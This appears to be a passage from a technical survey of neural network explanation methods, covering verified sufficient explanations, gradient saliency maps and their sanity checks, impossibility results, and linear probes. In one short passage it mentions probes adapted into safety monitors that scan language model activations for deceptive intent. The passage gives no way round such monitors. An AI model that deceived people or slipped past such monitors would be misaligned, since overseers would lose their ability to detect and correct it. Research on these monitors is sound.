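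VeriX, presented in 2023, computes explanations of images that hold when pixels change within a set radius. Wu explains why they often include pixels that a person would ignore. For an image of a 2, the explanation contains much of the white stroke but also black pixels on the left and in the middle, because the network might classify the image as a 0 or a 3 if these could turn white. For a system that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera on the wing, the explanation also includes an area of plain tarmac, because the presence or absence of the centre line there matters.

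Methods based on sampling can miss such dependencies. Anchors, a popular example, looks for parts of an image that preserve the decision in nearly all sampled variations of the rest. Wu took an Anchors explanation of a "keep right" sign and replaced the background, and the network classified the result as "yield" with 99.92% confidence. In *Explaining, Fast and Slow*, Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) checked Anchors explanations with a verifier and found that only 25% were sufficient on MNIST, 17% on the traffic signs of the GTSRB dataset and 3% on the small photographs of CIFAR-10. The verifier applies a stricter standard than Anchors aims for, since a single counterexample makes an explanation fail. Anchors was also far faster, taking about half a second per MNIST image, compared with two minutes for their own method.

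### Faster searches

The deletion algorithm needs hundreds of queries for even a small image, and each query is an NP-complete problem. VeriX+, the successor to VeriX that Wu and colleagues describe, reduces the number of queries by testing many features at once. It first tries to free half of the features. If this is safe, it moves on to the other half, and if not, it splits the first half and tests the parts. The result is the same as when features are tested one at a time. In the worst case this takes more queries than there are features, but it usually takes fewer because many neighbours in the ordering are safe to free together.

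VeriX+ also tests the most likely rival classes first. To prove that an image of a 2 is still classified as a 2, the verifier may have to rule out the nine other digits. If freeing a pixel can change the prediction, the new prediction is likely to be a class that already has a high score. For a convolutional network (a common type for images) on MNIST, testing likely rivals first cut the average time per explanation from 439 to 399 seconds, and testing features in groups cut it to 46.

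Another approach is to make each query easier. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues merge hidden units that behave similarly, which gives a smaller network that outputs a range instead of a single number. The range always contains the original network's output. If the lowest possible score of the predicted class is above the highest possible score of every other class, the explanation is sufficient for the original network too.

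In a simplified illustration, a network with three input features assigns class 2 to the input (0, 1, 1). Fixing the third feature is enough to guarantee this result, but merging three hidden units into one makes the calculated score ranges too wide to prove it. The range for class 2 is 17 to 59, which overlaps with the range of 4 to 28 for class 1. Merging only two of the units gives 37 to 55 for class 2 and 8 to 22 for class 1. These ranges don't overlap, which completes the proof.

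When a proof fails on the small network, the algorithm runs the apparent counterexample on the original network. If the class changes there too, the feature must stay fixed. Otherwise the algorithm splits some of the merged units and tries again. It produces the same explanation as the ordinary deletion algorithm, and Bassan and colleagues report that it took 41% less time on MNIST and 56% less on GTSRB. Even so, explaining one traffic sign took almost three hours on average.

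*Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2026) presents FaVeX, an algorithm that uses the similarity of consecutive queries, which often differ by a single free feature. FaVeX can reuse the case splits from the previous query. It also starts the search for a counterexample from the input that came closest to changing the class in the previous query, and varies only the new feature. On a traffic-sign network with two hidden layers of 50 units, these and a few other changes cut the average time to 30 seconds, from 477 with a search like that of VeriX+.

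A user may care about only one of the possible errors. For example, mistaking a stop sign for a 60 km/h sign is more dangerous than mistaking it for a "no passing" sign. ViTaX, the method in *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (Wang, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, 2026), lets the user choose the rival class. It ranks the features by the gradient of the rival's score, then searches for the longest list from the top of the ranking that can vary within the radius without the rival's score reaching that of the original class. It uses binary search, which takes about ten queries for an MNIST image. ViTaX took 12 seconds on average, compared with 700 for VeriX.

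Wang and colleagues also report that ViTaX explanations on MNIST contain 121 features, against 472 for VeriX, but the two numbers count different things. A VeriX explanation contains the features that must stay fixed, while a ViTaX explanation contains features that may safely vary, so a smaller ViTaX explanation gives a weaker guarantee. In their evaluation, the proof also covered only the chosen rival class, so the input could still be classified as a third class.

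### Explanations that are too large to read

A person can't learn much from a list of 500 pixels. De Palma and colleagues say that for a modern image network, a standard explanation can cover so much of the image that it is "too large to be meaningful". Proving that the set is sufficient doesn't make it easier to understand, and even the smallest explanation may be large.

The deletion algorithm tends to keep the features it tries last, so their order considerably affects the explanation. Ignatiev and colleagues first tried the pixels from top left to bottom right, and their explanations consisted mostly of pixels at the bottom of the image. They conceded that these explanations were logically correct but gave no reasonable hint of why the network had recognized the digit. Starting with pixels far from the centre gave more natural results.

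VeriX estimates each pixel's importance by blacking it out or inverting it and measuring how much the network's confidence changes. It first tries to free the pixels that seem least important. VeriX+ instead lets one pixel at a time vary within the radius and uses bound propagation to compute a lower bound on the predicted class's score. It first tries to free the pixels with the highest bound. For a convolutional network on GTSRB, the new order reduced the average explanation from 569 to 356 pixels. On MNIST, it reduced the average only from 106 to 101. The order affects only the size of the explanation, so the proof remains valid if the measure of importance is poor.

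Bassan and Katz group neighbouring pixels into bundles, and the algorithm fixes or frees each bundle as a whole. The pixels in the fixed bundles are still a sufficient explanation. There are far fewer bundles than pixels, so every run finished within the one-hour limit. The explanations contained more pixels, because a bundle stays fixed even if only one of its pixels matters. Bassan and Katz found them easier to understand, though their evidence is a comparison of sample images.

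Explanations can also be large because the verifier runs out of time. The usual algorithm keeps a feature fixed whenever a query ends without a verdict. This is safe, but it mixes features that matter with features the verifier couldn't decide about. De Palma and colleagues separate the two. Their example is a network for breast cancer data with nine features. The verifier proves that the first five can vary, finds a counterexample for the sixth and runs out of time on the seventh. The usual algorithm fixes the seventh, proves that the eighth can vary and runs out of time on the ninth, so the explanation is {6, 7, 9}. The new algorithm marks the seventh as unknown and lets it vary in later queries. The verifier then finds counterexamples for both the eighth and the ninth, so the explanation is {6, 8, 9}, with 7 listed as unknown.

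This explanation is larger, but it shows which features have a counterexample. For an MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the usual algorithm took about four hours per image and found no counterexamples, so all 452 pixels in the average explanation were there because of timeouts. The new algorithm took 74 minutes and found counterexamples for 207 of 457 pixels. These averages come from only three images. A counterexample may also depend on changes to the unknown pixels, so the result is less informative about each pixel than an ordinary minimal explanation would be. In one example, however, the pixels with counterexamples clearly showed how to turn the digit into another.

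Wu and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on whether an explanation's size measures its quality, but they found that size can be informative even if nobody reads the explanation. When they gave traffic signs to a network trained on digits, the explanations were much larger than for digits. Size separated the two kinds of image better than the network's confidence did. Explanations were also larger for misclassified digits than for correctly classified ones.

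For text, explanations can be short enough to read. Wu and colleagues applied VeriX+ to a small transformer that classifies film reviews as positive or negative. In a sentence that called a film one of the year's more intelligent children's movies, fixing "intelligent" and "movies" was enough to guarantee the classification, as long as the other words stayed within a small distance of their original values in the network's numerical representation. For reviews of more than 500 tokens (words or parts of words), explanations averaged 15 tokens, excluding explanations of 50 or more. The method does not yet scale to large language models.

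### Regions instead of lists of features

All of these explanations fix features at exact values. The explanation {x1} for the input (0.9, 0.6) applies only when x1 is exactly 0.9, though the example network's decision would be the same at 0.8. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (Labbaf, Kolárik and colleagues, 2025) replaces the list of fixed features with a formula describing a region of inputs in which the network is guaranteed to assign the same class.

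Craig interpolation can construct a formula over the input features that is enough to guarantee the network's decision. If two formulas A and B contradict each other, a Craig interpolant is a formula that follows from A, contradicts B and uses only variables that occur in both. Here A states the values of the original input's features. B consists of the network's equations, the limits of the domain and the condition that the class differs from the original input's class. A and B share only the input features, so the interpolant is a statement about those features. It is true of the original input because it follows from A. Any other input in the domain that satisfies it has the same class, because the interpolant contradicts B.

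In the example network, A is "x1 = 0.9 and x2 = 0.6", and B includes y ≤ 0. If h1 is off, y is at least 0.5, so B contradicts itself. If h1 is on, y equals 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 − 0.5, and B implies

2·x1 + 0.1·x2 ≤ 0.5

According to A, however, the left-hand side is 1.86. One possible interpolant is therefore 2·x1 + 0.1·x2 ≥ 1.86, which stays as close to A as possible. Another is

2·x1 + 0.1·x2 > 0.5

This is the negation of what B implies, and it is true of every positive input in the domain, so it is the network's exact decision rule. Under this rule, a higher x2 can make up for a slightly lower x1, which a list of fixed features cannot express. A solver could also have found a different proof, in which x1 = 0.9 rules out h1 being on, since h1 is on only when x1 is at most 0.5. An interpolant from this proof is x1 > 0.5, which is correct but covers fewer inputs and doesn't mention x2.

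Labbaf and colleagues tested the method on a network that predicts the risk of a heart attack from 13 features. It needed one query and 0.04 seconds per patient, compared with 13 queries and 0.08 seconds for an ordinary sufficient explanation. Some of the formulas described how pairs of features, such as age and cholesterol, work together. On MNIST, the method's running time grew much more slowly with the number of pixels than that of VeriX, which needs a query for every pixel, but it grew faster with the number of layers, probably because the underlying solver has no optimizations for neural networks.

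These formulas can also be too large to read, as Labbaf and colleagues acknowledge. For the heart attack network, a typical formula had 51 inequalities. With one interpolation algorithm, removing every unnecessary inequality left about four but took 17 seconds per patient, and the same procedure ran out of time on larger networks. On MNIST, the average formula had between 209 and 67,331 inequalities, depending on the interpolation algorithm. Labbaf and colleagues recommend choosing two or three features and computing a formula for those alone, with the others fixed at their original values. For pairs of features in the heart attack network, the reduced formulas had about nine inequalities and took 2.5 seconds. Each formula describes how the two features jointly affect the decision for one patient, but guarantees nothing if the other features change.

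## Gradient saliency compared with proof

A sufficient explanation of even a small image can take hundreds of solver queries. A saliency map takes a fraction of a second, because standard software computes the gradient for all pixels at once. The map also ranks the pixels, whereas a sufficient explanation only separates those that must stay fixed from those that may vary. On the example network, however, the top-ranked pixels can be exactly those left out of the set that guarantees the decision.

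### The gradient and Integrated Gradients

For a score S, the plain gradient gives feature i the value ∂S/∂xᵢ, the rate at which S changes when only xᵢ changes. At the input (0.9, 0.6), the example network's unit h1 is off, so y = 0.5 + 0.1·x2 for all nearby inputs, and the gradient is (0, 0.1). It ranks x2 first and gives x1 no importance. Yet {x1} is a sufficient explanation over the whole domain, while {x2} is not, because the network classifies (0, 0.6) as negative.

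Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, illustrate the problem with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 to 1 and stays flat from x = 1 onwards. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, although x is the only input. Their alternative, Integrated Gradients, compares the input with a baseline x′ that stands for the absence of information, such as a black image. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature has moved:

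```
IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α·(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα
```

The scores always add up to F(x) − F(x′), the difference between the network's output at the input and at the baseline. This property is called completeness, and it makes each score a feature's share of that difference.

With the baseline (0, 0), x1 rises from 0 to 0.9 along the line. The slope for x1 is 2 until x1 reaches 0.5, five ninths of the way, and 0 after that, so x1 scores 0.9 · 2 · 5/9 = 1.0. The slope for x2 is always 0.1, so x2 scores 0.06. The sum, 1.06, is the difference between the score of 0.56 at the input and −0.5 at the baseline. Now x1 ranks first, but other baselines give other results:

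| Baseline | y at the baseline | Score of x1 | Score of x2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −0.5 | 1.0 | 0.06 |
| (1, 1) | 0.6 | 0 | −0.04 |
| (0.25, 0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| (0.2, 1) | 0 | 0.6 | −0.04 |

With (1, 1) as the baseline, h1 is off along the whole line, so x1 again gets zero attribution. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline where the output is near zero. The output is exactly zero at both of the last two baselines, but x2 counts for the decision with one and against it with the other.

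Integrated Gradients also gives a score of exactly 0 to any feature whose value equals the baseline, however important the feature is. *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* points out that this happens to black pixels when the baseline is black. The VeriX explanation of a handwritten 2, by contrast, did include black pixels.

Sundararajan and colleagues defended integrated gradients with axioms because they could think of no experiment that would distinguish a flaw in the attribution method from a badly behaved network or an unnatural test image. They also argued that the straight line is the only path that always treats interchangeable features alike. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, report that others had found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. They give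 four new sets of axioms that do single the method out within a class of attribution methods.

Those may not be the right axioms. For the function min(x1, x2), the input (1, 3) and the baseline (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x1, while the averaging method behind SHAP gives each feature half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result seems "somewhat subjective". *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) drops completeness as overly restrictive and keeps only the requirement that the attributions for a weighted sum of models equal the same weighted sum of the models' attributions. Checking a claim with a solver leaves less room for preference. For example, x1 = 1 does not guarantee that min(x1, x2) stays at 1 or more, because x2 could fall to 0.

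### Sensitivity and sufficiency

The gradient (0, 0.1) is correct, because x2 is the only feature that affects the score near (0.9, 0.6), and this remains true as long as x1 is at least 0.5. Someone who wants to raise the score a little should increase x2. The sufficient explanation {x1} does not help with this, because it would be the same if the weight of h2 were −0.1 instead of 0.1, and increasing x2 would then lower the score.

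The gradient also isn't enough to determine a sufficient explanation. A second network that omits h1 and computes y = 0.5 + 0.1·h2 has the same score and gradient at (0.9, 0.6). But it classifies every input in the domain as positive, so the empty set is sufficient. The two networks differ only where x1 is below 0.5, and the gradient at (0.9, 0.6) contains no information about that region.

Sensitivity and sufficiency are therefore separate questions. A solver can also answer some sensitivity questions if someone states them as claims, such as "changing x1 by up to 0.3 never changes the score". That claim is true for (0.9, 0.6) and easy to prove. A saliency map comes with no such claim, so it is hard to say what would count as an error.

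### Sanity checks

A saliency map should at least depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). First, they replaced a trained network's weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down until all the learned weights were gone, and compared the maps before and after. Second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network until it had memorized more than 95% of the shuffled labels, so that it learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels. A method whose maps hardly change in these tests is no use for finding faults in a network.

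The plain gradient passed both tests, as did Grad-CAM, which uses the gradient with respect to the last convolutional layer to produce a coarse map of important regions. Guided backpropagation failed. It discards negative values as it passes the gradient back through the ReLUs, which gives cleaner pictures, but the pictures stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation maps, also failed. Adebayo and colleagues found the failing maps strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, which highlights the outlines in a photograph without using any network.

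Integrated Gradients maps still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had been randomized. The absolute values of the scores also remained correlated with the originals, but the rank correlation of the signed scores fell to about zero almost at once. *Investigating Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps with Image and Text Classification* (Kokhlikyan, Miglani et al., 2021) traces the surviving outline and correlation to the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ in the formula, which copies the image into the map whatever the weights are. Without that factor, the maps soon looked random. In a text classifier, the maps changed with or without it, probably because each word's score sums many numbers, so the copied pattern cancels out.

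Critics have since questioned what passing or failing these tests shows. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of task confounds the first test. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so a map that highlights the digit may be right for both the trained network and the random one. They built tasks in which the right map depends on training. In one, each image contained a digit and sometimes an added shape, and separate networks learned to identify either the digit or the shape. In another, each image combined two photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. On these tasks, guided backpropagation, like the plain gradient, highlighted the relevant object and gave clearly different maps for the random network. They conclude that the test gives no reason to prefer one of these two methods over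 the other, and may be too weak to separate most methods.

A sufficient explanation always depends on the network in that the weights are part of the query. A random network could still have the same explanation as the trained one, but the explanation would then be true of both.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that the test favors noisy maps. They prove that, under a common measure of image similarity, maps of pure random noise get nearly the best possible result, since two such maps have nothing in common. Gradients of deep ReLU networks resemble noise, which helps them pass. The test also randomizes layers starting from the output, so the early layers stay intact for most of it. If those layers filter out a patch of grass, the grass cannot affect the output whether the later layers are trained or random, and a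 faithful map should leave it dark in both cases. When Binder and colleagues instead covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, guided backpropagation clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

Researchers still use the test, though more cautiously. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) mentions its shortcomings and treats it as a complementary diagnostic. *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease detection, applied it to maps for 40 images of apple leaves. For Grad-CAM, the correlation with the original maps fell to 0.39 when only the final classifier was randomized. For SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of an image, the correlation was still 0.81 when the last block of feature layers was randomized too, and dropped to 0.32 only when earlier blocks were also randomized. Adebayo and colleagues had seen substantial changes in SmoothGrad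 maps when they shuffled the labels, so passing the test in one setting is weak evidence that a method will pass in another.

### Tests that remove features

The test that Binder and colleagues used is one of many based on the idea that, if a map is faithful, removing the features with the highest scores should change the output a lot. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, notes that researchers measure faithfulness in several ways that are not equivalent. One measure, called sufficiency, is the drop in the prediction when only the top features remain. Despite its name, it is much weaker than a sufficient explanation, because the test fills in the missing features in only one or a few ways, while a proof covers every way the domain allows.

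The choice of what fills the removed patches can determine the result of a deletion test. Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared saliency methods on a network that classifies breast MRI scans as malignant, benign or free of lesions. They removed patches of each scan in order of their saliency scores and recorded how quickly the network's confidence fell. Lower values are better in this test.

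When Poolpol and colleagues painted the patches black, random order scored 0.355 and the six variants did about the same, scoring between 0.346 and 0.358. When they instead blocked the network's access to the patches, random order scored 0.512 and the two best methods, Grad-CAM and Gradient Attention Rollout, both scored 0.336. The researchers suspect that black patches look so unlike real scans that they disrupt the network wherever they are placed. The classifier was only 57% accurate, so the ranking of methods may not carry over to better classifiers.

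Another kind of test compares the map with where a person would look, such as the outline of the animal in a photograph. Scaling up vision models has not reliably improved the maps by this standard, according to *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026). The test can also penalize a correct map if the network uses the background.

### Impossibility results

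In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) asked whether attributions help users with specific tasks, such as deciding whether increasing or decreasing a feature would raise the output, or whether small changes to a feature affect the output at all. Their theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including Integrated Gradients and SHAP. Linear here means that if a model adds up separate functions, one for each feature, then each feature's attribution depends only on that feature's function.

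For any rule that draws conclusions from such attributions, they prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is the rate at which the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is the rate at which it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Each is measured on the model for which it is lowest. A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can improve on one of these rates without doing worse on the other.

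The proof relies on the freedom a network has between the input and the baseline. Consider two functions of a single feature:

```
f(x) = 2x
g(x) = min(4x, 3 − 4x)
```

Both f and g are 0 at the baseline x = 0 and 1 at the input x = 0.5, so every complete method gives the feature a score of 1 for both, even though f is rising at 0.5 and g is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues show that one can construct such pairs for any local behaviour and any attribution, provided the networks can represent simple piecewise linear functions and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood. The example network shows the same effect. With the baseline (0, 0), x1 scores 1.0 at (0.9, 0.6), although changing x1 by up to 0.4 does not affect the output there.

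To check whether the worst-case theorem matters for networks that people actually train, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and tried both tasks on 20 inputs per network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all cases. The plain gradient, SmoothGrad and LIME, which fits a linear model to samples near the input, did much better on some of the tabular datasets. On images, where each feature was a single pixel, every method did about as well as guessing. Bilodeau and colleagues suspect that the networks for tabular data were simpler, which would make local slopes a better guide. They also prove that the plain gradient reliably detects whether the output responds to small enough changes in a feature.

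They suggest defining the task and then running the network many times. For ten features and a network whose output never changes faster than its input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of cases where a 5% change in the features moves the output by more than 1%, without false alarms. A verifier could answer the same question with a query, and an "unsatisfiable" result would also rule out the cases that the runs miss. However, repeated runs work on networks so large that a verifier would time out.

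*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) considers several equally good models instead of one. It gives a machine-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete when features are collinear, meaning that one is nearly a linear function of others. If income and rent almost always rise together, one model may rely on income and another on rent, so a faithful ranking for one model must differ from a faithful ranking for the other. Proofs don't remove this instability, since the sufficient explanations for the member of Congress also differed between four separately trained networks, though each was correct for its own network.

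### Counting how often an explanation holds

Anchors gives explanations that only need to hold nearly always, such as the rule "white and male", and reports the precision of each one. Precision is the share of inputs matching the rule that get the same prediction. In the example network, when x2 = 0.6, the score is positive whenever x1 is above 0.22. The rule "x2 = 0.6" therefore has a precision of 78% for the positive class if all values of x1 are equally likely. The rule "x1 = 0.9" has a precision of 100%.

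Anchors estimates precision from samples. Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*, checked the estimates with a relative of SAT solving. A model counter computes how many assignments satisfy a formula, instead of only whether there is one. They used networks whose weights and activations are all −1 or 1, which they could translate into pure true-or-false logic, and calculated

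precision = (matching inputs with the same prediction) / (all matching inputs)

Exact counting was too slow even for these networks, which had about 25 units per layer, so the study used an approximate counter with a known error bound. Its default settings guarantee only that a count is within a factor of 1.8 of the true value, but earlier studies had found typical errors of about 4%.

Anchors' precision estimates averaged about 0.99 across 300 inputs from each of three datasets. The precision found by counting was lower by an average of 0.13 for loan applications, 0.25 for reoffending and 0.34 for income. The gaps shrank to 0.08, 0.21 and 0.20 when Narodytska and colleagues counted only inputs that shared at least half of the remaining features with the original. Counting gives equal weight to every combination of features, including those that rarely occur in real life, so some of the gap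 may reflect a different choice of inputs rather than poor estimates. Counting is still a fairer test of Anchors than requiring a proof.

### SMUG: gradients that choose what to prove

Two methods combine gradients or attribution scores with solvers and verifiers. *Scaling Symbolic Methods using Gradients for Neural Model Explanation* first tested a general-purpose SMT solver on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 32 units. The solver had to find the smallest set of pixels that would preserve the prediction if all other pixels were black. It succeeded for 41 of 100 images and returned "unknown" for the other 59. Even the sets it found are weaker than sufficient explanations, because they are guaranteed to preserve the prediction only when the other pixels are black.

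The hybrid method, SMUG, gives the solver only part of the first layer:

1. Treat the activations of the first layer as inputs to the rest of the network, and score them with Integrated Gradients from a baseline of zeros.
2. Select the units with the highest positive scores (3,000 of them for ImageNet, a large collection of photographs).
3. Ask the solver for the smallest set of pixels that keeps all these units on when the other pixels are black.

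Each constraint is now a linear inequality about one unit, however many layers follow. This allowed SMUG to run on Inception-v1, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes. To save time, the solver kept or removed pixels in 4-by-4 blocks. The resulting masks covered about 17% of the image, compared with 43% for all the pixels connected to the selected units. SMUG also did better than Integrated Gradients on a measure that rewards small regions that the network still classifies correctly. But the same paper shows that this measure can be misleading. In a picture with a large and a small copy of the same cat, a brute-force search for the best-scoring region chose the small cat, though the network's confidence depended almost entirely on the large one.

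Unlike the full encoding, SMUG does not prove that the network still predicts the same class on the masked input. It proves only that the selected units stay on. In the example network at (0.9, 0.6), h1 is off and scores 0, while h2 scores 0.6 · 0.1 = 0.06, so SMUG would select h2. The smallest mask that keeps h2 on is {x2}. This mask sets x1 to 0, and the resulting input, (0, 0.6), has a score of −0.44, which changes the decision. The full encoding would have returned {x1}, because (0.9, 0) has a score of 0.5. SMUG's mask fails because the positive decision depends on h1 being off, and SMUG only requires units to stay on.

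The paper doesn't run masked images through the whole network, because they look so unlike the training images that the final prediction may be unreliable. This is a fair objection to judging explanations by blacking out pixels, but it doesn't restore the guarantee.

### EVA: attributions from verified bounds

Fel, Ducoffe and colleagues, in *Don’t Lie to Me!*, keep the form of a saliency map and replace the gradient with verified bounds. Their method, EVA, starts from a region B of inputs around the original. It uses bound propagation to calculate the "adversarial overlap", which is the highest possible score of any rival class minus the lowest possible score of the predicted class. If the overlap is zero or below, no input in B can change the decision. EVA then fixes a group of features u at their original values and calculates the overlap again:

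EVA(u) = overlap(B) − overlap(B with u fixed)

A group gets a high score if fixing it makes the decision much harder to change.

For the example network, the overlap is the highest possible value of −y. With a radius of 0.7 around (0.9, 0.6), y can fall to −0.1, so the overlap is 0.1. Fixing x1 keeps y at 0.5 or more and lowers the overlap to −0.5, so x1 scores 0.6. Fixing x2 lowers it only to 0.04, so x2 scores 0.06. The calculation also proves that {x1} is sufficient within this radius, since the overlap with x1 fixed is below zero. With a radius of 0.3, changing x1 no longer affects y, so x1 scores 0 and x2 scores 0.03. This reverses the ranking, which now matches the gradient's. EVA makes the choice of region explicit, whereas the gradient reflects only a very small region around the input.

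EVA's scores can be too high or too low, because each is the difference between two overlaps, both of which are guaranteed upper limits. Tighter bounds should therefore give better maps, and on MNIST they did. In the deletion test, where lower scores are better, EVA scored 0.148 with simple interval bounds and 0.089 with the tightest combination that Fel and colleagues tried. SmoothGrad, the best of the other methods, scored 0.185. EVA was also fast, because it calculated scores for the cells of a 12-by-12 grid instead of single pixels and needed no search. It took 1.3 seconds for 500 MNIST images, compared with 335 seconds for a method that uses adversarial attacks to search for counterexamples.

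Bound propagation did not scale to the ImageNet network, VGG-16, so Fel and colleagues ran random variations of each image through most of the layers, recorded the range of each activation near the end, and applied verified bounds only to the remaining layers. An untried variation could produce a more extreme activation, so the sampled ranges may be too narrow, in which case an overlap below zero proves nothing about the image. The maps were still competitive. They had the best result of the eleven methods when the most important parts were restored first, but SmoothGrad and even the plain gradient did better in the deletion test.

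## Probing compared with proof

Saliency maps and sufficient explanations describe how a network's inputs affect its decision, while probes are used to study the layers between input and output. Probing began as a diagnostic technique. According to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), researchers have since adapted probes into safety monitors that check a language model's activations for deceptive intent or high-stakes conversations, often with less compute than a classifier that reads the text. How useful such a monitor is in practice depends on what a successful probe detects.

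### Training and scoring a linear probe

To train a probe for a yes-or-no property, a researcher runs the network on labelled examples and records the activations z at the chosen layer. The network's own weights stay fixed. A linear probe has one weight for each unit, collected in a list v, and a bias b. It predicts "yes" when

v · z + b > 0

Logistic regression, the usual training method, converts this sum into a probability and adjusts v and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible. For a numeric property, such as the position of an object, the sum itself is the prediction.

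A probe's accuracy is informative only when measured on examples that were not used to train it. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained probes for 148 kinds of object on an image network, each with 50 images that contained the object and 50 that did not. Every probe classified all of its training images correctly, because the layer had far more units than there were images. On new images, the probes' average accuracy was 81%, compared with 50% for guessing.

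Accuracy depends on where the probe draws the line between "yes" and "no", so many researchers instead report the AUC, the probability that the probe scores a positive example higher than a negative one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) used AUC to compare probes on 113 datasets, for tasks such as recognizing front-page headlines. For numeric properties, the usual score is R², the share of the property's variance that the predictions account for.

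The main reason to keep probes linear is that a more flexible one might learn the task by itself. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) adds a mathematical reason. Two language models can give identical outputs even when one's final hidden layer is a rotated, stretched or shifted version of the other's. A probe that works on one model should then have an equivalent in the same family for the other. The paper proves that, among families of probes with a limited number of coefficients, only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet this condition. Linear probes are polynomials of degree 1.

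### Decodable, dominant and used

A high probe score shows only that a property can be decoded from the activations, but people often read more into it. They may conclude that the property accounts for most of the variation in the activations, or that the network uses it to reach its decisions.

In the example network, how well a probe recovers an input doesn't reflect how much that input affects the class. Suppose the inputs are spread evenly over the domain. A linear probe for x2 has an R² of 1 because h2 always equals x2. The best linear probe for x1 reaches only 0.8 because h1 is 0 for every x1 above 0.5. Each input accounts for four ninths of the variance in the hidden layer, and the last ninth comes from the bend in h1. By these measures, x2 is at least as important as x1, even though x1 alone determines the class for 95% of inputs and x2 matters only when x1 is between 0.2 and 0.25.

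A property can come to dominate the hidden layer's variance without any change in the network's outputs. If someone multiplies the weight from x2 to h2 by ten and divides the weight from h2 to y by ten, every score stays the same. A linear probe still decodes x2 perfectly, but x2's share of the variance rises from 44% to 99%.

### Control tasks

Early critics worried mostly about probes that were too powerful. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested probes that predict each word's part of speech from the activations of ELMo, a language model. For comparison, they created a control task in which each distinct word has a random tag that stays the same wherever the word appears. A probe can learn this task only by memorizing each word's tag. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on parts of speech minus its accuracy on the control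 task.

A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on random tags, so its selectivity, the difference between the two scores, was 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Its high accuracy on parts of speech is therefore weak evidence about ELMo, since it did nearly as well on random tags. Cutting the hidden layer to ten units raised selectivity to 16.6 with almost no loss of part-of-speech accuracy. Accuracy and selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer but more selective on the second, possibly because individual words are easier to identify from the first layer.

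*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task must come from the probe alone. A representation that identifies each word also determines the random tag the task assigns to that word, so success can partly reflect information in the representation. In that study, a new kind of probe appeared to be the least selective on the control task, but the other tests suggested the opposite.

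Control tasks are still in use, and Barez and colleagues present them as a baseline for probe accuracy. Researchers now also design them to test for a specific shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a model's step-by-step reasoning will work when transplanted. Early states work more often, so a probe could do well just by recognizing a state's position. The control therefore shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 main probes beat it, by an average of 0.28 AUC for one model and 0.26 for the other.

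### Why random features can be enough

Restricting the probe does not fully solve the problem, because a linear probe can succeed even on a network that has learned nothing. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) bases this argument on the theory of random features. In a layer whose units compute waves of random frequency and phase, no single wave resembles the property of interest, but a weighted sum of many waves can approximate almost any smooth function. A linear probe computes such a sum. With enough units, it will find one close to the property, so a high score may only show that the layer is wide.

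Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with a "linear world model", in which the activations are mostly a linear function of the properties:

f(x) = W·z(x) + μ + ε(x)

Here f(x) is the list of activations, z(x) is the list of properties and μ is a constant. The remainder ε(x) is uncorrelated with the properties and must have much less variance than W·z(x). Three proposed diagnostics are meant to tell the two situations apart.

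**Reverse predictivity** swaps the roles and predicts the activations from the properties:

reverse R² = 1 − (variance left unexplained) / (total variance of the activations)

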